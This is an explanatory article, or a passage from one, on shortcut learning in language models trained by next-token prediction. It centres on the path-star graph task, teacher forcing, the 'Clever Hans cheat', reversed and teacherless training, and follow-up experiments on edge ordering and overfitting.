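# Shortcut learning in next-token prediction on symbolic reasoning tasks

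## Next-token training and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning system to learn a rule that fits its training data without solving the problem its designers intended. Language models are susceptible to a form of it that arises from how they are trained. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers train it on correct text, and it predicts each token from all the correct tokens before it. On some problems, those earlier tokens make the later ones easy to predict. The model can then fit most of its training data with a crude local rule and never learn the procedure that solves the problem.

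Symbolic reasoning tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding the only path between two points in a network, make shortcut learning easy to study. They have exact rules and a single answer that a program can check. An experimenter can generate almost unlimited new instances and knows an algorithm that solves all of them, called the intended algorithm. Each instance consists of a problem statement, which is the tokens that pose the task, and answer tokens, which the model must produce. In "347+285=632", the problem statement is "347+285=" and, if every digit is a token, the answer tokens are 6, 3 and 2.

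### Training and generation

Write $p$ for the problem statement, $r_1, \dots, r_L$ for the answer tokens, and $r_{<i}$ for the answer tokens that come before the $i$-th. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole answer into single steps:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_L \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})$$

The probability of 632 is the probability of a 6 given the problem, times the probability of a 3 given the problem and the 6, times the probability of a 2 given the problem and 63. This identity holds for any distribution over sequences.

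Training follows the same split. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, the work that set off most of the current discussion, write the objective as a sum over answer tokens. With $q_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns, developers look for the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,r)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log q_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})\right]$$

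where the expectation runs over correct pairs of problem and answer. The part that matters is $r_{<i}$. These tokens come from the correct answer, whatever the model itself would have produced. The name for this is teacher forcing, and the correct earlier answer tokens that the model receives are the revealed prefix. One addition problem therefore becomes three exercises: predict 6 from "347+285=", predict 3 from "347+285=6", and predict 2 from "347+285=63". A model that fails the first exercise and favors a 5 still gets the correct 6 as input for the second. Teacher forcing can look like an arbitrary design decision, but as *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out, the correct context simply follows from maximum-likelihood training and the chain rule.

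At test time, the model uses autoregressive inference, conditioning on its own earlier tokens because the correct ones are not available. It draws a first token $\hat r_1$ from $q_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$, appends it to the input, draws $\hat r_2$ from $q_\theta(\cdot \mid p, \hat r_1)$, and continues until the answer is complete. If the model starts the sum with a 5, the 5 stays in the input for every later digit.

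People use "next-token prediction" for both training and generation, and Bachmann and Nagarajan think much of the argument about the limits of language models has gone wrong because of this ambiguity. The distinction matters because a defect in training needs a different remedy from a defect in generation.

### What the chain rule guarantees

The usual defense of next-token prediction starts from the chain rule. For any distribution over answers, a predictor that gives the true conditional probability of each next token reproduces the distribution exactly when sampled one token at a time. If each problem has only one correct answer, this predictor puts all its probability on the correct token at every step. Producing answers token by token therefore doesn't in itself prevent a large enough model from solving such a task.

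This proves that a perfect next-token predictor exists. It does not show that training will find it. Training starts from arbitrary or inherited parameters and improves $J$ by small adjustments on a finite set of examples, and the chain rule has nothing to offer about where that process ends up. (Some polynomial passes through any finite set of points, too, but that fact does not tell anyone which curve a fitting routine will return.)

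A model that maximized $J$ over the whole distribution would be the perfect predictor, so the problem is not the objective's maximum. *Generalization in Generation* makes the related point that a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing. But $J$ is a sum, and each term can be improved by any available means. If a simple rule predicts well on nearly all the terms, only the few that remain push the model towards the intended algorithm. Whether they are enough depends on how the model learns, which the chain rule does not determine.

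### Shortcuts and simplicity bias

The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on examples that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution still works.

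They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched category, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

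For a symbolic example, suppose a model is trained to output the largest number in a list, and every list in the training data happens to be sorted in ascending order. The model sees "2 5 7" with the answer 7 and "1 3 8" with the answer 8. The intended algorithm compares all the entries, but copying the last entry also fits every example. This shortcut works as long as the lists are sorted, but on "9 4 2" it returns 2 instead of 9.

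Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to choose the simpler of several rules that fit the same data, which here would mean copying. Geirhos and colleagues link it to stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's parameters, which favours simple functions, and to the usual loss, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. But simplicity depends on the learner. They note that a convolutional network, whose design makes location hard to use, would not have taken the shortcut with the stars and moons. A rule that takes few words to describe may therefore not be simple for a given network.

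Induction heads are an example of what transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, can do easily. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that after "A B … A" it predicts B. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, this takes two layers: the first stores with each token a record of the one before it, and the second uses that record to find the token to copy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that induction heads also play a large part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Models also use shortcuts when they learn in context, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys many of them.

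Teacher forcing calls for a wider definition of a shortcut than the one from image classification. The star-and-moon network received the same kind of input in training and at test. A language model in training also sees the revealed prefix, so a rule may predict $r_i$ from $r_{<i}$ while hardly using what makes the problem hard. Such a rule can fit the training targets but help little on a new problem, where the model has to produce the prefix itself. A shortcut here is any rule that fits the training targets without carrying out the intended algorithm, whether or not it does well on new instances. Bachmann and Nagarajan call a shortcut that reads the prefix the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that took its answers from its trainer's cues.

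That makes a worse kind of failure possible. The model that copies the last entry of a list fails out of distribution, meaning on instances of a kind that the training data did not contain. One can excuse this failure because the data never ruled out copying, and adding unsorted lists is an obvious remedy. An in-distribution failure is harder to excuse, because the model fails on test problems that come from the same generator as the training problems and have the same size and format. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the same distinction. The shortcuts that earlier work had found in transformers break when, for instance, the numbers in a multiplication grow longer, while the Clever Hans cheat is accompanied by failure on new problems of the same kind the model trained on.

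### Compounding error and exposure bias

A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate over long outputs. If each token is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, an answer of $L$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-\epsilon)^L$. At an error rate of 1%, a 200-token answer is entirely correct about 13% of the time. Yann LeCun popularized this argument in 2023.

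Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to some level $s$. With a per-step accuracy of $a$, the answer is roughly $\ln s / \ln a$ steps. At 99% accuracy, a model has about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of getting through 693. So although errors compound over long answers, a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

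The prediction that accuracy decays exponentially with output length assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no self-correction, and real models violate all of these to some degree. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with integers and asked them, turn after turn, to add the value of a named word to a running total, a task that requires no planning. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and more planted errors made it fall further. Larger models were no less affected, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. In *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long step-by-step outputs, the error rate per entry also rose with length in most cases. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive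 exact tasks stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped faster than exponentially.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that reliability should decay far more slowly than the formula predicts. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and infer that the risk of error should be concentrated in a small number of decisive tokens. Their model combines other people's findings, and they have not fitted it to any benchmark. It also suits prose better than arithmetic, where a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. For symbolic tasks, the formula is probably a fair first estimate, and if anything it overestimates a language model's accuracy on long answers.

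The argument that errors accumulate assumes that the model has learned a good next-token predictor and errs only occasionally. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that a program around such a model could check each step, back up after a mistake and recover the right answer. They ask whether training produces such a predictor at all. To show that failing to learn the predictor and accumulating errors are independent problems, they describe two models. The first picks its first token at random from the plausible options and makes no mistakes after that, so errors don't accumulate, but most of its answers are still wrong. The second has learned the right procedure but has a small chance of error at every step, so it fails only when answers get long. A checking program can correct the second model's mistakes, but for the first it could only try the options one after another, and the program would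 then be making the choice that the model never learned to make.

Exposure bias is a different criticism, though the two are often raised together. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the term for the mismatch between training on correct prefixes and generating from the model's own. A model trained only on correct prefixes gets no practice at continuing from a mistake. One remedy is to mix the model's own predictions into its training input while keeping the original targets, but they point out that those targets may not fit the new input. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. They preferred reinforcement learning, which rewards the model according to the quality of the whole output.

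It is less clear how much harm the mismatch does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) quantifies the effect and finds that teacher-forced models do accumulate errors. But in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), a transformer language model still generated fairly good text from 100-token prefixes, even when some of them had their words shuffled. This test is lenient because fluent prose can follow almost anything. In arithmetic, a wrong digit makes the sum wrong no matter what the model generates next.

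*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses "exposure bias" to mean the compounding of errors, but the two are distinct. Errors compound even if a mistake does not affect the model's later accuracy, whereas exposure bias is a reason to expect that accuracy to fall after a mistake.

Neither compounding errors nor a mismatch between training and generation prefixes can explain a wrong first answer token. The model predicts that token from the problem statement alone in both training and generation, so there are no earlier answer tokens to be wrong or to differ between the two. If a model fits its training set but does no better than chance on the first answer token of new problems from the same generator, it never learned the next-token predictor that both explanations assume it has.

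## How revealed answer tokens can teach the wrong rule

Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task on which trained models fail in just this way. Their argument concerns lookahead tasks, in which an early answer token depends on tokens that come later in the answer. It runs as follows:

1. Under teacher forcing, the model makes every prediction after the first with part of the answer in view.
2. In some tasks, that part of the answer is enough to predict the next token with a simple rule, one that skips whatever makes the task hard.
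3. Training finds the simple rule early. From then on the model predicts the later tokens almost perfectly, so they hardly contribute to the loss and no longer push the model towards the intended algorithm.
4. The simple rule does not work for the early tokens, and the intended algorithm is far harder to learn from those tokens alone than from the whole answer.
5. The model therefore ends up with an excellent rule for the later tokens and a guess for the early ones, and it fails on new problems from the generator that produced its training data.

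One can check by hand whether a task allows a simple rule for predicting the later tokens. The argument about how soon a network learns that rule, and how hard the early tokens are to learn afterwards, rests on informal reasoning and experiments. More data of the same kind would not obviously help, because a rule that predicts the later tokens of every possible instance fits an infinite training set as well as a small one.

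### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which a model finds a path through a path-star graph. This graph has one start node, from which $d$ separate arms lead outwards. Each arm has $m$ nodes, counting the start, and the arms never branch or meet again. The graph therefore has $d(m-1)$ edges (links between two nodes) and $d(m-1)+1$ nodes. The problem statement lists every edge, with the node nearer the start written first, and then gives the start and a target, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write out the arm that ends in the target, beginning with the start.

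The generator picks the node labels at random for every graph, so memorizing that node 2 followed node 8 in one graph doesn't help a model with another. It also shuffles the edges, so their position in the list doesn't reveal the answer.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with $d = 3$ and $m = 4$. Shuffled, the edges in the problem statement might read:

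5→10, 4→8, 1→3, 2→7, 4→5, 9→1, 8→2, 4→9, 10→6

The start is 4 and the target is 7. The list can be rearranged into three arms: 4 9 1 3, 4 8 2 7 and 4 5 10 6. The second arm ends at 7, so the correct answer is 4 8 2 7.

Under teacher forcing, a model predicts the answer one token at a time, with the correct earlier tokens revealed. It can copy the initial 4 from the start named in the problem statement. Setting the 8 aside for now, the model must next predict the 2 from the prefix 4 8. Only one edge begins with 8, and it leads to 2. Likewise, the only edge that begins with 2 leads to 7, though the model could also get the 7 by copying the named target. This lookup is the simplest form of the Clever Hans cheat. It gives every node after the leading node (the first one after the start) in every path-star graph, without using the target.

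An induction head can almost perform this lookup, so a transformer should learn it easily. The list contains 8 twice, at the front of 8→2 and at the end of 4→8, so the head must also learn to use only the one at the front.

The prefix does not determine the leading node. It contains only the 4, and three edges begin with 4, leading to 8, 5 and 9. To choose correctly, the model has to use the target. It can work backwards from 7 along the edges 2→7, 8→2 and 4→8 until it reaches the start, which shows that the leading node is 8. This requires no trial and error, because every node except the start has exactly one edge leading into it. The model could also follow all three arms outwards and pick the one that ends in 7, but that takes more work. Either way, it has to work out the 2 before it writes the 8, although the 2 comes later in the answer, and it has to do so without writing down any intermediate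 results.

The task is thus easy when solved backward, because a very short program can trace the few links back from the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan deliberately made it easy so that a model's failure would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of the problem.

### What the training scores conceal

Suppose that a model has learned to copy the start and to look up edges. It has also learned that the leading node must be one of the three nodes attached to the start, but it has no way of telling which. The best it can do is to give each of them a probability of 1/3. Under teacher forcing, it then gets three of the four answer tokens right every time and the leading node right a third of the time, for a token accuracy of

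$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 + 1}{4} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 83\%$$

Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole correct answer, is

$$-\left(\log 1 + \log \tfrac{1}{3} + \log 1 + \log 1\right) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$$

With 100 possible labels, a model that guesses uniformly at each of the four positions has a loss of $4 \log 100$, or about 18.4. Copying and looking up edges therefore removes about 94% of the loss. But when the model generates an answer by itself, it picks one of the three arms at random and follows it to the end without error, so its answer is right a third of the time.

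The discrepancy grows with the length of the arms. In general, such a model has a token accuracy of $1 - (1 - 1/d)/m$ and a loss of $\log d$, and it finds the right arm with probability $1/d$. With two arms of 20 nodes, it predicts 97.5% of the tokens correctly but chooses the right arm only half the time. Someone who looked only at token accuracy would think the model was good and had just a few small errors left to fix. The formula for compounding errors is also misleading here. It gives an accuracy of $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%, for the whole answer, and predicts that longer answers with the same accuracy per token would be correct less often. The true figure is 50% at any length, because all of the error is at a single token.

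### Lost supervision

The model may still learn the correct rule. All of the remaining loss comes from the leading node, so training still pushes the model to predict that node. Unless the model memorizes its training graphs, the most general way to reduce this loss is to learn to trace the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is now much harder to learn than it was at the start of training, and they call a token like the leading node indecipherable.

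They argue that the full answer contains helpful steps, but in the wrong order. Read backwards, 4 8 2 7 follows the intended algorithm, which starts at the target and finds the node before it, then the node before that. If the model had to produce the 2 from the problem statement alone, it would have to learn a single backward lookup, from 7 to 2. It would then need only one more lookup to find the 8. The later part of the answer is a kind of chain of thought, a set of intermediate steps normally written out before a final answer, except that here the steps come after the token they would explain. But the model already uses the edge lookup to predict the 2 perfectly from the 8 in the revealed prefix, so it no longer learns anything from the 2 about how to work back from 7.

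The model still has to learn the entire chain of lookups from its end result. An arm of $m$ nodes has $m-1$ edges, and Bachmann and Nagarajan count one step for each, although the last step, back to the start, only confirms the result. They suppose that the model fills each step with one subroutine from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates. One candidate might find the current node in the edge list and return the token just before it, while another might return the token two places before it. With $l$ steps, there are $|\mathcal{C}|^l$ ways to fill them. If even one step is wrong, the trace ends at an arbitrary node, and the model's choice of leading node is no better than a guess. A chain with three correct steps out of four therefore scores no better than a chain with none, so training gives no signal that the model is close.

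They state the general claim as Proposition 3. Suppose that a task requires composing $l$ subroutines from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates with discrete outputs. Suppose also that the first $k$ answer tokens are sensitive, which means that a change to any one subroutine completely alters each of them. Then learning the task with supervision from those $k$ tokens alone takes time

$$\Omega\left(|\mathcal{C}|^l\right)$$

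which means that the time grows at least in proportion to $|\mathcal{C}|^l$. In the path-star task, the leading node is the only sensitive token still to be learned. With 10 candidates and 4 steps, which corresponds to arms of five nodes, there are 10,000 combinations. If the learner had a target for each step, it could settle the steps one at a time and would need to try at most 40 candidates. With arms of 20 nodes, there are 19 steps and $10^{19}$ combinations, against 190 candidates tried one step at a time.

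The proposition gives a reason to expect that the difficulty rises steeply with the length of the arms, but it does not explain why a model would already fail with arms of five nodes. A computer can easily search ten thousand combinations, and nobody knows how many candidate subroutines a neural network in effect chooses from. Gradient descent also adjusts continuous weights instead of trying combinations one after another, so it may be able to benefit from partly correct solutions that the discrete picture rules out. Bachmann and Nagarajan list the lack of a formal proof of their arguments among the limitations of their work, so the proposition is best read as a precise statement of an intuition.

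The exponential bound also depends on assumptions, which Bachmann and Nagarajan present as a list of cases where a model could learn the leading node. A model might have seen the same task earlier in training with the steps spelled out, or it might be biased toward using the same subroutine at every step. The second case is a particular problem for the path-star task because the intended algorithm repeats one lookup. A learner with that bias would have to try 10 candidates rather than 10,000. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it doesn't have to reuse a subroutine, but the bound holds only if it also has no bias toward doing so. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that one could construct variants of the task in which the steps differ. They also acknowledge that repeating a single lookup allows parallel solutions, which need not learn the steps as a sequence and could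 make the problem tractable.

Short arms are another exception, because if $m = 3$, the leading node is the node before the target, and a single lookup finds it. That probably explains why Nagarajan says in an *FAQ* on his website that he would expect a model to solve the task if its training data mixed graphs of varying complexity. The model would learn the first backward lookup from the short arms and build on it with the longer ones, as in a curriculum. So the argument depends on all the arms in the training set having the same number of nodes, and on that number not being very small.

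The last exception is memorization. If the training set contained every possible order of the edge list, a model could ignore the labels and memorize where the leading node appears in each order. A graph with two arms of five nodes has 8 edges, which can be listed in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on 200,000 graphs, so each order came up about five times on average. Memorization was therefore possible in principle on this graph, their smallest, but the models did not learn to do it. A graph with five arms of five nodes has 20 edges and more than $10^{18}$ orders, far too many to memorize this way.

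### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two transformers and a state-space model. They trained the smaller transformer, a 12-layer model they call GPT-Mini, from scratch. The other was GPT-2 large, a 36-layer model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text in 2019, and they trained it further on the task. They also trained Mamba, the state-space model, from scratch to find out whether the failure was specific to transformers. Mamba is a recurrent model that carries a running summary through the sequence instead of looking back at every earlier token.

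In each experiment, the 200,000 training graphs and the test graphs came from the same generator, with the same number of arms, the same number of nodes per arm and the same 100 possible labels. The models were trained to fit the training set perfectly, which GPT-2 large usually did after about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Models that took less compute to train were run for up to 500 epochs to rule out grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

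The models fit the training graphs perfectly, including the leading nodes. They had no rule for predicting leading nodes that worked on new graphs, so they must have memorized the leading node for each training graph. The calculation above, which gives a loss of $\log d$, therefore describes only what the models could do on new graphs, since they had no loss left to reduce on the training graphs.

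On new graphs, the results were almost exactly what one would get by choosing an arm blindly. These are the figures for GPT-2 large, in percent:

| Arms ($d$) | Nodes per arm ($m$) | Blind choice of arm | Whole answer correct | Random arm followed to its end | Leading node correct when it is the only target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 |
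| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

GPT-Mini and Mamba got between 48.5% and 49.8% of whole answers right with two arms and around 20% with five. Both scored zero on the 20-arm graph, which has 80 edges. All three models had trouble fitting even the training data for that graph.

To test whether the models relied on the edge lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a randomly chosen arm. In the small example, the model would get the prefix 4 5 although the target is 7. A model that applies the lookup mechanically would continue with 10 and 6 and finish at the wrong node. GPT-2 large and GPT-Mini followed the random arm to its end at least 99.7% of the time on every graph except the one with 20 arms, and Mamba did so between 95.9% and 99.5% of the time. Every training answer ended in the named target, so the models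 could have learned to copy the target into the final position, but they wrote the last node of whichever arm they were on.

The graph with 20 arms doesn't fit this pattern, and the two figures for GPT-2 large are hard to reconcile. The model got 3.5% of whole answers right, so it must sometimes be able to follow an arm to its end, yet it scored 0.0% when it started on a random arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the exception only to the difficulty of training on such a large graph.

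High adherence to a random arm shows that a model uses the lookup, but not that the lookup did any damage. Following the edges correctly produces the later nodes once the leading node is right, and a model that had mastered the whole task might well do the same. The models failed at the leading node. On graphs with $d$ = 2, 3, 5 and 10 arms of five nodes, their accuracy at that node was close to $1/d$. They had learned which nodes were attached to the start and chose among them at random.

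When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-Mini the correct leading node and let it generate the rest, its accuracy hardly fell, even with arms of 40 nodes. The model's failures therefore came from predicting the leading node, the only token the prefix did not help it predict, rather than from compounding errors.

The lookup might still do harm in two ways. It might draw the model into a bad solution that it then cannot leave, even though the leading node is easy to learn by itself, or the leading node might be hard to learn by itself and the lookup might merely leave the model with nothing else to learn from. To separate these explanations, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the arm from the training targets and trained GPT-2 large to predict only the leading node. Accuracy stayed at chance even without a revealed arm to exploit (last column of the table), which favors the second explanation,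 lost supervision. Frydenlund, who got the same result, agrees that the lookup does not overwhelm the model directly but suspects that part of the difficulty lies in how the shuffled edge list represents the graph.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic failure. Frydenlund used a smaller transformer with 6 layers, ten times as many training graphs, and a fresh shuffle of the edges in every epoch. He ran 11 trials each for graphs with two, three, four and five arms of five nodes, and the model failed to learn the task in all 44. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data for graphs with two arms of five nodes, and accuracy under ordinary next-token training stayed at 50%. This agrees with the claim that more data of the same kind doesn't help, at least for small models on this graph.

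### Reversed answers

If the argument is right, a model should succeed when the answer no longer contains an indecipherable token. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by having the model write the arm backwards. In the example, the answer becomes 7 2 8 4. The 7 is a copy of the target, and each later node is the only one with an edge leading to the node just written. The graph, the models and the training objective stay the same.

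With reversed answers, the two models trained from scratch went from chance to between 96.2% and 100% on every graph except the one with 20 arms, where they still scored zero. GPT-2 large reached at least 99.6% on every graph. Frydenlund's small transformer learned the reversed task in all his trials.

The models still predict each node from the revealed prefix with a single lookup, as in the Clever Hans cheat. But here the intended algorithm is to look up the previous node at each step, starting from the target, so the models' simplicity bias helps them learn it.

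The success shows that the models can read the edge list and that gradient descent can teach them the backward lookup from 200,000 graphs. It does not show whether they could learn to find the leading node first. A model that writes the arm backwards writes out each intermediate node, so it only has to take one step at a time. A model that writes the arm forwards has to take all the steps internally before it writes the leading node. This computation is harder to learn, and that difficulty could be the obstacle whether or not a shortcut is involved.

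### Teacherless training

Bachmann and Nagarajan's other intervention addresses that gap. They kept the answer in its original order and removed the revealed prefix instead. In teacherless training, the model receives a row of identical dummy tokens where the earlier answer tokens would be. Writing $u_{<i}$ for $i-1$ copies of the dummy token, the objective is to maximize

$$J_{\text{teacherless}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,r)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log q_\theta(r_i \mid p, u_{<i})\right]$$

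The targets $r_i$ are the same as before, but the model must now predict each one from the problem statement, because the dummy tokens show only its position in the answer. At test time, the model again receives dummy tokens and never sees its own output. Monea, Joulin and Grave had proposed this set-up in 2023 to make text generation faster.

Without the prefix, the edge lookup no longer works. In the example, the model cannot predict the 2 from the 8 because it cannot see the 8. It has to find the 2 by looking up what comes before 7, so the later nodes once again teach the model to trace the arm.

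In most cases this proved too hard. Bachmann and Nagarajan report results for three models on six kinds of graph, and 13 of the 18 combinations had 0.0% accuracy. The models mostly failed to fit even their training data, which Bachmann and Nagarajan think is probably because there was no simple rule to use instead. Ordinary training gives better results, since a model that has learned the edge lookup at least writes some arm of the graph, which is sometimes the correct one by chance.

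The method did succeed in five cases. GPT-2 large reached 99.9% with two arms of five nodes, 98.8% with two arms of ten, 99.0% with five arms of five and 97.8% with ten arms of five. GPT-Mini reached 99.9% on the smallest graph and failed on all the others. Mamba never succeeded. In the five successful cases, the model found the leading node on new graphs, which ordinary training had never achieved. It did so without writing anything first, so it must have worked out the arm internally before it produced the first uncertain token.

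Bachmann and Nagarajan expected a model in this situation to learn the arm from its far end. The node before the target is the easiest to deduce from the problem statement, because it takes a single lookup. Once the model can do that, the node before it takes one more lookup, and so on back to the leading node. In their measurements on graphs with five arms of five nodes, GPT-2 large did become accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, although nobody had prescribed this order. The model learned even the leading node from the problem statement alone, which contains everything needed to find it. In this task, that counts against a 2023 suggestion by Du, Mei and Eisner that some tokens might be hard to learn from left to right because the crucial information only appears later in the text.

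Bachmann and Nagarajan take these results as confirmation that the Clever Hans cheat caused the original failure by absorbing supervision. The successes support this explanation, since only the prefix changed while the model, the graphs and the targets stayed the same. But the evidence is thin, because four of the five successes come from a single pretrained model, which still failed with arms of 20 nodes. Its earlier training or its size may have mattered as much as the missing prefix. The successes do establish that a transformer can represent the solution and that gradient descent can find it, at least sometimes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) accordingly describes the failure as one of optimization under the next-token objective, and calls the path-star task "a minimal textbook adversarial example" to next-token learning.

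### Stories, large models and other limits

Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more about tasks such as writing fiction. They sketch a story in which Bob, a friend of the hero Alex, suddenly attacks him and loses the fight. As he dies, Bob explains that he is a double agent who was ordered to attack Alex and failed on purpose. The writer had to think of this explanation before writing the betrayal, but the reader learns it only afterwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on thousands of such stories would learn to predict the explanation from the betrayal and the defeat, which are both in the revealed prefix. The explanation would then no longer help the model learn how to set up a betrayal. When writing on its own, the model would produce arbitrary twists and improvise reasons for them later.

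They have not tested this and say that doing so would not be straightforward. The analogy is also loose. In a path-star graph, each node determines the next, so the lookup leaves nothing to learn from the later nodes. A betrayal and a defeat are compatible with many explanations, so a model that reads them in the prefix will still often be wrong about what comes next, and some of the supervision should remain. In the FAQ, Nagarajan concedes that the striking form of the failure needs arms that do not branch, and that language does branch. He thinks a milder form could still matter, because training effort that goes into fitting such cheats may be wasted even if the model eventually recovers.

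Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 experiments used models that were small even then, and they note that they did not test any as large as Llama 2 or Mistral, which were current at the time. They expect that a model could avoid the difficulty if it had learned path-finding step by step in earlier training, or if it could see a picture of the graph. People have since told Nagarajan that their favorite language model solves the puzzle easily. He replies in the FAQ that the result was meant to show what happens when developers try to teach a model a skill it lacks by collecting demonstrations and training on them token by token, not to test what existing models can do. He agrees that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought would solve the path-star task, but doubts that they would help with every skill, for instance where rewards are very rare.

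Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated the failure only on path-star graphs, apart from hints of a similar effect in three-digit addition. They believe that it extends to other problems that require lookahead, but they have not worked out which ones, and they say it is unclear whether it affects ordinary text generation.

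## Does the shortcut cause the failure?

Whether the path-star failure matters for other tasks depends on what causes it. There are three candidate explanations, which are easy to confuse because all predict that ordinary training will fail.

The Clever Hans cheat could stop the model from learning to predict the leading node when it otherwise would, or it could use up supervision that the model needs. Alternatively, the cheat could do little harm, and the task could be hard for another reason, such as the shuffled edge list.

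Bachmann and Nagarajan hold the lost-supervision view. Frydenlund, who worked from a preprint, reports that their final version and an exchange with one of them made this clear. The strength of their claim is less clear. Frydenlund notes that they call the leading node harder or potentially intractable to learn in one place, and say in another that learning it may become impossible.

Crowding out is the least likely of the three, since models trained on the leading node alone also stay at chance. Frydenlund's models stayed at chance even with 2 million training graphs.

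### An easier edge list

Frydenlund then went back to the full answer, which brings the cheat with it, and changed how the problem statement presents the graph. Instead of shuffling all the edges, he kept each arm's edges together and in order and shuffled only the arms. The graph from the earlier example might then read:

4→5, 5→10, 10→6, 4→8, 8→2, 2→7, 4→9, 9→1, 1→3

He also moved the query (the start and the target) from the end of the problem statement to the beginning. In a decoder-only model, the usual kind of language model, each token can use only the tokens before it. If the target comes last, the model has to process all the edges with no information about which arm is needed.

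These are the percentages of runs, usually out of 11, in which a model learned to write at least 95% of answers correctly. All the arms had five nodes.

| Model and input | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ | $d=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, edges shuffled, query first or last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder-only, arms in order, query last | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Decoder-only, arms in order, query first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
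| Encoder-decoder, edges shuffled, structured samples | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only, edges shuffled | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only, edges shuffled, structured samples | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Encoder-only as above, with more layers | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

The model learned the task every time when the arms were in order and the query came first. The revealed prefix was still available, so a model can learn the leading node alongside the cheat if the leading node is easy enough to find.

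But the model could have got this result without learning to trace an arm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) points out that in an ordered list, the leading node is always the same distance before the target, so the model can count back a fixed number of positions without following any edges. The paper therefore introduces a fairer test, in which each arm's edges still appear in order but are interleaved with edges from other arms, so counting back no longer works. Decoder-only models then learned graphs with two, three and four arms of five nodes in every run, and graphs with five arms in three of five runs. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from edges that appear in the wrong order. A decoder-only model needs one rule for joining an edge to an earlier one and a different rule for joining it to a later one.

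### Overfitting and other kinds of model

Many of the models that failed in 2024 had overfitted. Frydenlund traces this to the number of possible problems. With $|V|$ possible labels, there are

$$Z = \frac{|V|!}{(|V| - d(m-1) - 1)!} \times d$$

ways to pair a labelled graph with a target. For 100 labels and two arms of five nodes, that comes to about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$. A training set of 2 million will almost never contain the same graph with two different targets, so the model can link an answer to accidental features of the graph and ignore the target. Frydenlund's remedy, which he calls structured samples, adds copies of each graph with other targets to the same training batch. Then only the target can account for the difference between the answers.

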